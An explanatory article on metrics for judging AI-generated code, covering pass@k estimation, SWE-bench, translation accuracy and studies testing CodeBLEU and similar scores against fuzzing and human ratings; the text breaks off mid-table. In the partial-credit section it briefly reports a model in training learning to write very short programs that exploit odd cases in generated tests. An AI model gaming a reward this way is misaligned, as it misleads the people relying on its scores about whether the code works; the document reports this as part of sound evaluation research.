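A simpler formula underestimates pass@5 on average. It takes the share of samples that pass, say 30%, and computes the chance that five in a row fail as 0.7^5, which makes pass@5 equal to 1 - 0.7^5, or 0.832. That would be correct if the model's true pass rate on the task were exactly 0.3, but three passes out of ten is only an estimate of that rate, and errors in the estimate don't cancel out. With two passes the formula gives 0.67, which is 0.16 lower, while with four it gives 0.92, only 0.09 higher.

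Suppose the true rate is 0.3 and the researcher repeats the experiment many times. The simple formula then averages 0.76 with 10 samples, 0.80 with 20 and 0.83 with 200, so the same model looks better when the researcher draws more samples. The formula with C(n, k) averages 0.832 for any number of samples n that is at least k. Chen and colleagues proved that, whatever the pass rate, this average does not change with n. This matters because sample sizes vary. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), the StarCoder evaluation used 200 samples per task for open-source models and 20 for models available only through a paid interface.

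*SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) used the older method of drawing exactly k programs per task. This method also has no bias, but its result is noisy because each task contributes only a yes or a no. Drawing more than k programs reduces the noise, and *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) advises drawing two to four times k.

The chance that at least one of several samples passes has to be estimated for each task before it is averaged across tasks. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval tasks on which a single Codex sample passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The chances of at least one pass in ten samples are about 1, 0.84 and 0.05, which average 0.63. Averaging the three pass rates first (0.36) and then calculating the chance for ten samples would give 0.99, because that treats the hard task as if it were of medium difficulty.

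For k above 1, pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which sample is right. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample per task. With 100 samples per task, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the tasks. When Chen and colleagues picked one of the 100 without using the tests, by taking the sample with the highest average probability per token, it was correct for 44.5% of the tasks. So pass@100 is a fair measure for a programmer who already has tests, but it greatly overstates what a user who sees one suggestion will get.

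### Repeated success and mixed agents

pass^k is the chance that all k attempts pass, so it measures reliability. Its unbiased estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k). With 3 passes in 10, pass^2 is 3/45, or 0.067, whereas squaring the pass rate gives 0.09. Here the simple formula errs upwards, as Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, point out.

They also give a method for when k is larger than the number of samples, which the exact formulas can't handle. It estimates how pass rates are spread across the tasks and calculates the scores from that. On 3,600 science questions with five attempts each, it cut the average error at k = 60 from 13.65 percentage points to 1.42. They didn't test it on code, and they recommend the exact formulas whenever there are at least k samples.

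*Is there a future for models in the LLM era?* (Calamo, Mecella and Snoeck, 2026) reports pass@k and pass^k for whole Java applications, together with compile@k, which measures only whether the code compiles. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) estimates the chance that at least one of k different agents (models that can use tools and work in several steps) succeeds when each runs once. If one agent passes 3 runs out of 10 and another passes 5 out of 10, the estimate is 1 - 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65. Multiplying the failure rates causes no bias here because the two sets of runs are independent.

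### Partial credit

Under the all-tests rule, candidate A scores 0, the same as an empty file. That seems harsh for a one-character mistake, since Dibia and colleagues found that failing code can still be useful to programmers.

The share of tests passed gives partial credit. APPS reported it because so few programs passed every test that the strict score was too noisy. Chen and colleagues used only the strict score. In the table above, candidate A passes two of the four tests and the program that returns the first item passes three, so the share depends more on the mix of tests than on how close either program is to being right. Scores of 0.5 and 0.75 also overstate how useful these programs are to someone who needs the largest item.

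Partial credit is more attractive in training, where a model learns from its scores. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) drew 16 samples per task from a small model, and on 59.62% of the easiest tasks in the training set, none of the 16 passed every test. A strict score gives the model nothing to learn from on such tasks. Gu and colleagues used the share of tests passed as the training signal, but at first their model learned to write very short programs that exploited odd cases in the automatically generated tests. They stopped this by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

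### Translated code

A translation from one programming language to another is correct if it does what the original does. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues, 2020) introduced computational accuracy, the share of translated functions that give the same outputs as a known good version for every test input. The test functions came from a programming website that had published them in C++, Java and Python. The paper compared each translation with the published version in the target language, so both could run in one script.

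Lachaux and colleagues had to supply only inputs, not expected answers, and they generated ten random inputs per function. One function checks whether a number, given as a string, is divisible by 13. With random letters as input, both the original function and a broken translation would nearly always return False. They therefore alternated between strings of letters, strings of digits and strings of zeros and ones, and checked by hand any function that returned the same output for all ten inputs. When comparing outputs, they required whole numbers to match exactly and allowed a small tolerance for decimals. For functions that return nothing, they compared the changed arguments.

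Compilation rate, the share of programs that compile, takes less work to measure because it needs no inputs. In 2019 it was quite informative, since compile errors made up 88.7% of the failures in Kulal and colleagues' system. But its meaning depends on the language. When Lachaux and colleagues translated C++ to Java, 27.2% of the translations failed to compile and 4.4% crashed while running. For C++ to Python those figures were 0% and 36.5%, because Python has no separate compilation step and many of the same mistakes appear only when the program runs. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques*, found that translations of whole classes had a relatively high compilation rate but much lower computational accuracy.

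### Changes to existing projects

In a repository task, a model has to change a large existing project. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 such tasks from 12 popular Python projects. The model receives the code and an issue (a bug report or feature request) and produces a patch (a file that lists the lines to change). The tests come from the developers who originally resolved the issue.

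Jimenez and colleagues ran those tests before and after the developers' fix and kept two groups. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the fix and passed after it, so they check whether a patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests passed both times, so they check whether it breaks anything else. Suppose `largest` started with `best = 0`, so it returned 0 for `[-5, -2]`. A patch that returns the item closest to zero would pass a fail-to-pass test on that list but fail a pass-to-pass test on `[1, 3, 2]`, where it returns 1.

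A patch succeeds only if it applies cleanly and passes every test in both groups. The average task has about 121 tests, nine of them fail-to-pass.

Tests taken from a developer's fix can depend on that developer's choices, much as a similarity score depends on the reference program. If the fix added a function and the tests call it by name, a model that chose another name would fail. Jimenez and colleagues removed such tasks because even a human programmer might find them impossible.

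### What execution costs

Most of the work comes before any model runs. Jimenez and colleagues started with 93,139 proposed changes and found 11,407 that resolved an issue and also edited the tests. They then had to get the old versions of each project running again, which meant working out by hand the Python version, libraries and installation steps for every release. Only 2,294 tasks remained after this stage and the checks on the tests.

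Part of this work is now automatic. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a group of LLM agents that build the environment and run the tests for projects in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. With the small model GPT-4.1-mini, the agents produced valid tasks from 269 of 671 issues (40%), at an average of $0.045 per task.

These drawbacks were part of the case for CodeBLEU. In September 2020, three months after Lachaux and colleagues introduced computational accuracy, Ren and colleagues called that metric "weak in universality and practicability". They were right that every language needs its own set-up, but benchmark builders have since done much of that work, and others can reuse it.

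Simple tests are easy to convert from one programming language to another. *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation* (2021) automatically generated tests for hundreds of thousands of Java functions. Short scripts could convert these tests to Python and C++ because they contained only plain inputs and expected outputs. A later benchmark, MultiPL-E, translated the tasks and tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, another set of Python problems, into 24 languages. Fan and colleagues list 11 benchmarks for code translation. The four without tests are from 2021 and 2022, and all five from 2023 onwards have tests.

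Repository tasks have spread beyond Python more slowly because each project has its own build tools. The Java tasks that *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) uses define success as SWE-bench does, but they need separate infrastructure for Maven and Gradle, the usual Java build systems.

Ren and colleagues' objection still applies most to new or private languages. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated HumanEval and MBPP into Gleam and MoonBit, two young languages with little public code. They left out 33 of the 560 tasks as too specific to Python. ChatGPT drafted the tests, but it was so weak in both languages that the drafts needed major fixes, and the researchers had to inspect every test by hand.

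## Experiments on pairs built to mislead the metrics

A similarity metric is a tempting substitute when nobody has written tests, so it matters what raises its score. Researchers can find out by building pairs of programs that behave the same but look different, or look nearly the same but behave differently. Candidates A and B form a small experiment of this kind, and CodeBLEU gives the wrong one a much higher score. Two hand-picked programs are weak evidence about a metric in general, but several studies have run such experiments on hundreds or thousands of pairs.

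### Shuffling a translation

Tran and colleagues ran an early experiment of this type in 2019. They took the idea from Callison-Burch and colleagues, who had used it in 2006 to criticize BLEU as a score for translation between human languages. BLEU ignores where an n-gram occurs, so one can cut a text wherever it already fails to match the reference and rearrange the pieces without losing any matches.

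Candidate A has one such point. Every n-gram that contains the wrong `<` fails anyway, so the code before the operator and the code after it can trade places:

```
best: best = x return best < def largest(xs): best = xs[0] for x in xs: if x
```

The tokens are the same 27 as before and the same n-grams match, so BLEU is still 0.90. Python would reject the result as a syntax error.

Tran and colleagues shuffled the output of mppSMT, the best of their three systems for translating Java to C#. In their printed example, the shuffled method begins `public bool } String name )` and its name appears on the last line. Over 375 methods, the average BLEU was identical before and after the shuffle. A developer with more than eight years' experience in both languages scored every method from 0 to 4, based on whether it did the same job as the reference and, if not, whether it was worth fixing. Rescaled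 to 0–1, the developer's average score fell from 0.88 to 0.62, a drop of about one point on the original scale.

RUBY's average was 0.258 lower for the shuffled methods, almost exactly the same drop as the developer's. This must be partly because RUBY falls back to comparing strings when code no longer parses. Restoring the scrambled version of candidate A takes 16 edits, which gives a string similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.96 for A itself. *Excision Score* (2025), a paper on scoring edits to code, points out that edit distance depends on the overall order because it is computed over the whole sequence.

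The experiment shows that two systems with equal BLEU scores can differ in quality. We learn less from it about everyday use, because real translators don't shuffle their phrases at random and a compiler would reject most of the shuffled code. Code that runs and looks right is a harder test for a metric. The experiment also relied on a single rater.

### CrystalBLEU and distinguishability

Two unrelated Java programs share many n-grams just because both are written in Java. Eghbali and Pradel (2022) argued in *CrystalBLEU* that these "trivially shared" n-grams keep BLEU from distinguishing similar programs from programs that merely use the same language. Their remedy, as the *CrystalBLEU* package documentation describes it, is to count all n-grams of one to four tokens in a large body of code, then compute BLEU while ignoring the 500 most frequent.

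In the list task, the filter would probably discard `def`, `(`, `)` and `:` but keep `largest` and `xs`, which are rare in code generally. It does little to lower candidate A's score, because A shares all the rare tokens with the reference. The filter also needs a cut-off. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), on generating driving scenarios for simulators, cites Eghbali and Pradel's recommendation of 500 and a workable range of 100 to 1,000 for Java and C++. A suitable value for Python is less clear.

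To show that the filter helped, Eghbali and Pradel introduced a measure called distinguishability:

```
distinguishability = average score of equivalent pairs / average score of non-equivalent pairs
```

A value above 1 means that the metric gives equivalent programs higher scores on average than non-equivalent ones. One of Eghbali and Pradel's data sets came from ShareCode, an online programming competition. Two programs counted as equivalent if they solved the same problem and passed all its tests, and non-equivalent if they solved different problems. Eghbali and Pradel concluded that CrystalBLEU separates similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times better than BLEU and an earlier variant of BLEU for code.

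The weak point of these experiments is that their non-equivalent pairs are solutions to different problems, which researchers rarely need to tell apart. When researchers score generated code, every candidate attempts the same task as the reference, and the hard part is telling good attempts from bad ones.

### Matching tokens by learned vectors

*CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) compares tokens by similarity instead of requiring exact matches. It uses CodeBERT, a neural network trained on code, to turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the token and the code around it. The metric runs the candidate and the reference through the network separately, each with the task description in front if there is one, then discards the vectors for the description and for punctuation. It computes the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point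 the same way, between every candidate token and every reference token. Precision is the average similarity between each candidate token and its best match in the reference. Recall is the average similarity between each reference token and its best match in the candidate. The final score combines the two, weighting them equally or favoring recall.

Soft matching gives credit to different words that play similar roles. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples pairs `math.sqrt(x)` with `x ** 0.5`, which share only the token `x`. In another, the reference finds the position of an item in a list. One candidate reports only whether the item is there, in nearly the same words, and a second finds the position with a different kind of loop. BLEU and CrystalBLEU score the first candidate higher, although it is wrong, while CodeBERTScore scores the second higher. But soft matching can also blur differences.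 Zhou and colleagues treat `os.rmdir(folder)` as equivalent to `shutil.rmtree(folder)`, although the first deletes a folder only if it is empty. By their description, CodeBERTScore removes punctuation and other symbols except arithmetic operators, so the `<` in candidate A could affect the score only through the vectors of its neighbours.

On the ShareCode programs, CodeBERTScore had the highest distinguishability of the metrics that Zhou and colleagues compared:

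| Metric | Distinguishability, Java | Distinguishability, C++ |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| BLEU | 2.36 | 2.51 |
| CrystalBLEU | 5.96 | 6.94 |
| CodeBERTScore | 9.56 | 9.13 |

Zhou and colleagues also showed that distinguishability, the ratio of equivalent pairs' scores to other pairs' scores, is not very reliable, even in their own results. Raising every score to a power greater than 1 leaves the order of the programs unchanged but inflates the ratio. If equivalent pairs score 0.9 and the others 0.7, the ratio is 1.29. Squaring the scores raises it to 1.65, and taking the tenth power raises it to 12.3. By choosing the power, Zhou and colleagues pushed CodeBERTScore's distinguishability to 120,000. They recommend comparing metrics by how they rank programs.

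Even the 9.56 seems to depend on scale. Unrelated Java programs average 0.78 on raw CodeBERTScore and no score exceeds 1, so the ratio of raw scores could hardly go above 1.28. Zhou and colleagues also describe a rescaled version that moves this 0.78 down to 0. They call the change cosmetic because it doesn't affect ranking, but it greatly affects distinguishability. Whether the ratio is above or below 1 depends less on scale than its size does, since raising any two scores to the same power never changes which is larger.

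### The LoCaL benchmark

Dristi and Dwyer built the largest set of such pairs, LoCaL ("Looks Can Lie"), for their 2025 study. It has 3,117 pairs of Python programs, each made of a reference solution and a variant of it. The references come from all 164 HumanEval tasks and the 100 longest programs from each of MBPP, APPS and PIE, a collection of slow programs paired with faster equivalents. They chose long programs because these offer more places to make changes.

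The experiments used two kinds of variant. The first kind looks different from the reference but works the same. To produce these, GPT-4 was asked to speed up the reference using one or more of five strategies, such as a better algorithm or storing results for reuse, and it could answer that no optimization was possible. PIE came with its own faster versions. The second kind looks nearly the same but works differently. These came from MutPy, a tool that makes one small change at a time, such as deleting an arithmetic operator or making a loop run zero times. Candidate A would be a typical result. Programmers normally use such "mutants" to check whether their tests catch errors.

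An earlier benchmark, *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (2024), used small edits that preserve behaviour. Dristi and Dwyer found that automatic refactoring tools usually change too little to mislead a metric, so they used optimization instead.

| Kind of variant | Pairs | Average surface similarity | Average functional similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 465 | 0.644 | 0.985 |
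| Mutated | 2,652 | 0.922 | 0.093 |

Surface similarity is the average of the programs' textual similarity, measured by edit distance, and the similarity of their syntax trees. Functional similarity comes from differential fuzzing, which runs two programs on the same large set of automatically generated inputs and counts how often the outputs agree. Like computational accuracy, differential fuzzing needs no expected answers.

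The fuzzer, Atheris, produces random bytes without accounting for what a task requires. If a function takes a sorted list and its length, for example, most random inputs would be meaningless. Dristi and Dwyer therefore had GPT-4 draft rules for valid inputs to each task and checked all of the rules by hand. They then ran each pair of single functions on 2,000 inputs and each pair of whole programs on 1,000, repeated this five times, and averaged the results.

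Functional similarity is the share of inputs a program gets right, so it depends on which inputs are common. On lists of five different random numbers, half of them negative on average, Candidate A never returns the largest item and gets 0. A program that returns the first item is right one time in five and gets 0.2. One that starts from `best = 0` fails only when all five numbers are negative, so it gets about 0.97 despite the bug. Functional similarity is therefore better at confirming that a mutant is badly broken than at confirming that a program is correct.

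### Scores that follow appearance

In their first experiment, Dristi and Dwyer used 1,000 pairs from PIE in which both programs do the same thing. A metric that measured only function would give every pair the same score. They tested CodeBLEU, CrystalBLEU, CodeBERTScore and CodeScore, a neural network trained on execution results to predict how well code works. For each metric, they calculated Spearman's correlation between its scores and the pairs' surface similarity.

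| Metric | Correlation with surface similarity |
|---|---|
| CodeBERTScore | 0.88 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.87 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.59 |
| CodeScore | 0.35 |

CodeBLEU's correlation with the surface measure is partly built in, because syntax-tree comparison makes up half of the surface measure and at least a quarter of CodeBLEU. CodeBERTScore's correlation is more surprising, since its learned vectors were meant to capture similarity beyond the wording. CrystalBLEU's lower correlation isn't entirely a sign of a better metric. For some pairs its filter removed nearly all the overlap and the score was zero, even though Dristi and Dwyer ignored only the 50 most frequent n-grams instead of 500. They expect the correlation would be higher with fewer zeros.

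Their second experiment was a harder test of distinguishability. They first copied Eghbali and Pradel's design in Python, with 100 equivalent pairs from PIE and 100 non-equivalent pairs made by matching solutions to different problems. They then kept the equivalent pairs but replaced the non-equivalent ones with new pairs, each containing a program and a mutant whose outputs differed on all 1,000 inputs. The table gives averages over ten repetitions of the whole procedure.

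| Metric | Score for equivalent pairs | Score for solutions to different problems | Distinguishability | Score for mutants | Distinguishability with mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 2.97 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 8.60 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 1.33 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

With mutants, the ratios for all four metrics fall below 1, so a broken near copy scores higher on average than a working rewrite. CrystalBLEU goes from the best ratio to the worst. It did well before because its filter removes the common n-grams that solutions to different problems share, but a mutant shares far more than those with its original.

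The size of each drop means less. Dristi and Dwyer report a drop of 95.3% for CrystalBLEU and 28.0% for CodeBERTScore, but CodeBERTScore could not fall far because it gives even unrelated programs 0.71. Zhou and colleagues' objection to comparing ratios across metrics also applies here. The scores themselves are better evidence. Every metric rates the mutants between 0.97 and 0.99, although the mutants never gave the right output.

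### Error figures and what they mean

Dristi and Dwyer also treated each metric's score as a prediction of functional similarity and measured the average size of the error. For example, if a pair scores 0.9 but its outputs agree on 20% of inputs, the error is 0.7. For comparison, they ran the same fuzzing on 854 pairs from CodeScore's test data.

| Metric | CodeScore's test data | LoCaL, all pairs | LoCaL, optimized | LoCaL, mutated |
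|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| CodeScore | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

On the LoCaL pairs, the metrics' error rose by 0.47 on average, and CodeScore's rose from a near-perfect 0.08 to 0.75. CodeBERTScore gives LoCaL pairs 0.91 on average regardless of what the code does, so it seems to do well on the optimized pairs because the right score for nearly all of them is close to 1. Dristi and Dwyer found that surface and functional similarity differed by 0.86 on average in the 100 worst errors of each metric, and that the metrics did worse on whole programs than on single functions.

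Mutants make up 85% of LoCaL, and its pairs agree on only about 23% of inputs overall. A metric that gave every pair 0 would have an average error of about 0.23, and one that gave every pair 1 would have about 0.77. CodeBLEU and CodeBERTScore do slightly worse than always giving 1. That is a remarkable failure, but it is also a result of how the pairs were chosen, because in almost all of them the resemblance is misleading. The figures show how badly the metrics can go wrong and are not typical error rates. The CodeBLEU paper also never presented a score of 0.5 as a prediction that half the outputs would match.

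### Retraining CodeScore

Unlike a fixed formula, a trained metric can be retrained on the kinds of pairs that mislead it. Dristi and Dwyer retrained CodeScore on 2,026 pairs, replacing a growing share of the original training data with LoCaL pairs. They kept the PIE pairs out of training and tested on 259 of them and on 259 pairs from CodeScore's original test data. For each mixture, they trained five models and averaged the errors.

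| Share of LoCaL pairs in training | Error on LoCaL test pairs | Error on original test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.07 | 0.48 |

Replacing a tenth of the training data with LoCaL data halved the error on LoCaL. Training on LoCaL alone cut that error by about 85% but raised the error on the original data by about 9%. Dristi and Dwyer call the study exploratory and suggest that such data might make metrics robust.

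There are two reasons for caution. First, the retrained models were poor on the original data throughout, with errors of 0.40 to 0.48 compared with 0.08 for the released CodeScore, so it means little that their performance there stayed steady. Second, the models may have learned to reverse the old bias and mark down whatever resembles the reference. That rule works well on LoCaL, where near copies are nearly always wrong and heavy rewrites nearly always right, and it would also work on the test pairs from PIE, which follow the same pattern. Correct near copies, such as a program with one variable consistently renamed, would show whether a model relies on this rule, but the LoCaL recipe isn't designed to produce any.

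### Beyond single-edit mutants

LoCaL covers only Python, and a person had to check the input rules for every task. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) automates that step and adds Java. An LLM writes a generator, a small program that turns the fuzzer's random bytes into valid inputs. The tool runs the generator on 100 random byte sequences and checks that it doesn't crash and that the reference accepts its output. If a check fails, the LLM gets the error messages and tries again, up to three attempts in total. The fuzzer then looks for inputs that reach new parts of either program, until it has 1,000 different ones or 60 seconds have passed. Two programs that both fail on an input count as agreeing, so the reference for the list task and candidate B, which both crash on an empty list, would still match.

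Dristi and Dwyer tested the tool on 500 pairs from five benchmarks. Half of the variants were mutants, and the other half were independent solutions to the same task, some by human programmers and some by the model Qwen 2.5 Coder. The independent solutions are more like the code that people want to score. They used the share of the benchmark's tests on which the two programs agreed as the true functional similarity. CodeScore was the only similarity metric designed for code that they included, and they ran it only on Python, the language of its training data.

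| Spearman's correlation with true functional similarity, Python | Mutants | Independent solutions |
|---|---|---|
| CodeScore | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| DIFUZZI | 0.81 | 0.90 |

CodeScore does better on the independent solutions than on the mutants, so testing on mutants alone would have understated its performance on more natural code. Even at 0.52, though, it still puts many individual programs in the wrong order. DIFUZZI has the advantage of running the programs, but, as Dristi and Dwyer point out, agreement on a thousand inputs does not prove that they are equivalent. It also compares only return values and printed output, so it would miss a program that writes the wrong thing to a file.

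The same study showed three LLMs the reference and asked them to judge the pairs, and they had the opposite weakness. They recognized 95% to 100% of the broken mutants as different from the reference, but only 51% to 82% of the independent solutions that behaved differently. Dristi and Dwyer suspect the models had seen common mutation patterns in training.

### How often real code looks like this

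None of these experiments measures how often a model's output falls into the misleading regions. Dristi and Dwyer define two such regions. In the first, surface similarity is at least 0.90 and functional similarity is at most 0.10. In the second, surface similarity is at most 0.65 and functional similarity is at least 0.90. About 60% of LoCaL's mutants fall in the first region, and 51% of its optimized programs fall in the second. Of the 854 pairs sampled from CodeScore's test data, none fall in the first and 6.9% fall in the second. An algorithm set these boundaries from the data, placing them where the four metrics' errors were largest compared with the rest.

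So when a model writes a function from scratch, it may rarely produce a program that is nearly identical to the reference but wrong on almost every input. A model is also likely to make different kinds of mistakes from those MutPy inserts. It may misread the task or forget an unusual case, which can produce a program that looks unlike the reference and fails on 3% of inputs. LoCaL provides little evidence of how a metric would score such a program.

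Near copies are much more common when the model starts from existing code. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025), a review of research on that task, discusses models that revise code in response to a reviewer's comment. The required change usually affects a few lines or tokens, so the original code, the correct revision and any wrong revision look alike. A model that makes a different small change is still likely to get a high CodeBLEU score, and in one study the review covers, the median was above 80 out of 100.

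Models often change a program's behaviour when they rewrite it. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to simplify or speed up working Python programs and tested 3,538 of the results with differential fuzzing. Depending on the model, between 19% (GPT-4o) and 35% (Codestral) of the rewrites changed the program's behaviour on at least one input. Stronger models have been released since. The study didn't measure how closely the failed rewrites resembled the originals, so it doesn't show how many of them CodeBLEU would have scored highly.

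That failure rate isn't directly comparable with the result in LoCaL, where optimized programs, most of them by GPT-4 or from PIE, agree with their references on 98.5% of inputs, because the two studies count errors differently. One wrong output in 2,000 makes a rewrite a failure in the study that reports the failure rate, but lowers its score in LoCaL by only 0.0005.

Scoring code by resemblance is a fault only when the metric is meant to measure what the code does. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) tests CrystalBLEU, RUBY and other metrics on plagiarism detection, where a barely altered copy should score high.

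## Studies that compare the metrics with human ratings

Misleading pairs show that a similarity metric can fail badly, but researchers picked or built those pairs to be hard. Studies with human raters use programs that models wrote for ordinary tasks, and check whether people rate the programs with higher metric scores higher. The papers that introduced RUBY and CodeBLEU each included such a study, and each found that its own metric agreed with people better than BLEU did. In a third study, researchers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, tested both metrics on Python code and found them no better overall than general text metrics.

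### RUBY and one developer

Tran and colleagues started from 34,209 methods that developers had ported by hand from Java to C#, and drew 375 at random for each translation system. One developer rated the systems' versions, with the Java original, the human port and a link to the project for context. The scale was:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | Does the same as the human port and needs no changes |
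| 3 | Needs minor changes, and the developer is willing to make them |
| 2 | The developer can't decide whether to reuse it |
| 1 | Some parts are reusable, but the developer is not willing to fix it |
| 0 | Useless, easier to rewrite |

The developer gave 2,250 scores in about 45 hours, a little over a minute each. Tran and colleagues then calculated Spearman's correlation between these scores and each metric, separately for each system:

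| System | BLEU | RUBY | String similarity | Tree similarity | Graph similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lpSMT | 0.570 | 0.747 | 0.533 | 0.786 | 0.823 |
| mppSMT | 0.523 | 0.815 | 0.549 | 0.820 | 0.910 |
| GNMT | 0.658 | 0.764 | 0.692 | 0.734 | 0.927 |

The average correlation with human ratings is 0.775 for RUBY and 0.583 for BLEU. BLEU is only loosely related to the ratings of individual methods. Translations by mppSMT that earned full marks had BLEU scores from 0.5 to 1, and lpSMT translations with a BLEU score of about 0.75 earned ratings from 1 to 4.

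The graph similarity's figures, which look best, cover only the methods for which Tran and colleagues could build a graph, fewer than two thirds even for mppSMT. Code has to be fairly good before a tool can build its graph, so the 0.910 for mppSMT leaves out the worst third of that system's output. The BLEU figure of 0.523 covers all of the output, so a fair comparison would compute BLEU on only the methods that have graphs.

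RUBY itself covers every method and has a large lead over BLEU, but some of that lead may have little to do with comparing structure. For lpSMT, two thirds of the RUBY scores are string similarities. String similarity alone reaches only 0.533 on that system, while RUBY reaches 0.747, so mixing the levels must add information. Part of that information is probably just whether the code parses, because code that doesn't parse drops to the string level, where scores tend to be lower. A compiler can check whether code parses without a reference program.

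Tran and colleagues chose the order of RUBY's levels from these correlations and tested RUBY on the same three systems. With only one rater, there is no way to tell how much of the result reflects that developer's taste.

### CodeBLEU and ten judges

Ren and colleagues used three tasks: writing Java from a text description, translating Java to C#, and fixing bugs in Java functions. They compared four systems on each of the first two tasks and three on bug fixing. Ten people who knew Java and C# rated every system's output for 50 inputs per task, from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). For translation, human programmers counted as one of the four systems. Their translations received an average rating of 4.25, though only 63.5% matched the reference exactly.

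Ren and colleagues averaged the ratings for each system and calculated Pearson's correlation with each metric's average:

| Metric | Text to Java (4 systems) | Java to C# (4 systems) | Bug fixing (3 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| BLEU | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| Tree match alone | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
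| Data-flow match alone | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.983 |

CodeBLEU correlates better with human ratings than BLEU does on all three tasks, but exact match, the crudest measure, correlates best on bug fixing. Ren and colleagues explain that a small bug usually has one obvious fix, and that the judges marked the outputs with that fix in mind. The syntax-tree match alone correlates better than the full CodeBLEU on two tasks, so they recommend giving more weight to the structural parts.

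The averages behind these correlations show that a task with higher CodeBLEU scores can have lower human ratings. On bug fixing, the three systems had CodeBLEU scores of 81 to 84, and the judges gave them between 1.4 and 2.0 out of 5. On text to Java, the best system had a CodeBLEU score of 31, but the judges gave it 3.1. A bug-fixing system starts from a function that is already almost identical to the reference, so it gets a high CodeBLEU score even if it fixes nothing. A correlation within one task doesn't reveal this, because adding 50 points to every system's score would leave the correlation unchanged.

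### What four points can support

A correlation calculated from three or four systems is very uncertain. Fisher's method gives a rough 95% interval for a Pearson correlation r calculated from n points:

```
z          = 0.5 * ln((1 + r) / (1 - r))
error      = 1 / sqrt(n - 3)
interval   = z - 1.96 * error  to  z + 1.96 * error
back to r  = tanh(each end of the interval)
```

For text to Java, CodeBLEU's correlation with human ratings is 0.977, calculated from four data points. The Fisher transformation gives z = 2.23 with a standard error of 1, so the 95% interval for z is 0.27 to 4.19. This corresponds to a correlation between about 0.26 and 0.999.

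The same calculation gives 0.08 to 0.999 for BLEU on that task, so the two intervals overlap almost completely. For BLEU on translation, the interval is -0.22 to 0.999, which includes zero. Bug fixing has three systems, so n - 3 is zero and the method gives no interval. A metric that ranked three systems at random would match the judges' order one time in six.

Fisher's method is only approximate for so few points. BLEU and CodeBLEU were also tested on the same four systems with the same judges, so the difference between them is somewhat less uncertain than the separate intervals suggest. Still, a lead of 0.977 over 0.967 on four systems is very weak evidence.

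Ren and colleagues ran significance tests and found reliable differences between systems with neighboring CodeBLEU scores. They split the 500 test programs for each task into 20 blocks of 25 and compared the systems block by block. The results show that a system's lead in CodeBLEU would hold on other test programs, but not that people would prefer the system with the higher score.

Tran and colleagues' figures are much more certain, because each comes from 375 methods. Calculated the same way, the interval for BLEU on mppSMT is about 0.44 to 0.59, and for RUBY it is about 0.78 to 0.85. So RUBY's scores clearly agreed with that developer's ratings better than BLEU's did.

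### Why BLEU scores 0.58 in one study and 0.94 in the other

Both studies used translation from Java to C#, yet BLEU's correlation with human ratings is 0.58 in one and 0.94 in the other. The main reason is that Tran and colleagues compared individual methods within one system, while Ren and colleagues compared system averages. A made-up example with three systems and four programs each shows how far the two can diverge:

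| System | BLEU of its programs | Ratings of the same programs | Average BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 30, 50, 50 | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 40 | 2 |
| 2 | 40, 40, 60, 60 | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 50 | 3 |
| 3 | 50, 50, 70, 70 | 3, 5, 3, 5 | 60 | 4 |

Within each system, programs with high BLEU scores get the same ratings as programs with low ones, so the correlation is 0. Across all twelve programs, it is 0.4. Across the three system averages, it is 1, because averaging removes the variation within each system and leaves only the steady improvement from one system to the next.

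A metric's average scores also agree with average human ratings more easily when the systems differ greatly in quality. Ren and colleagues' translation systems ranged from an older phrase-based system with a BLEU score of 45 to human programmers with 81, and almost any sensible measure would rank those two correctly.

*David vs. Goliath* shows the same effect with one set of ratings. Eleven researchers with automotive backgrounds rated code in Scenic, a language that describes traffic scenes for a driving simulator. Five models each wrote scripts for 30 scenes, and the raters saw a video of each resulting simulation along with its code.

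| Pearson's correlation with the ratings | BLEU | ChrF | Edit similarity | CrystalBLEU |
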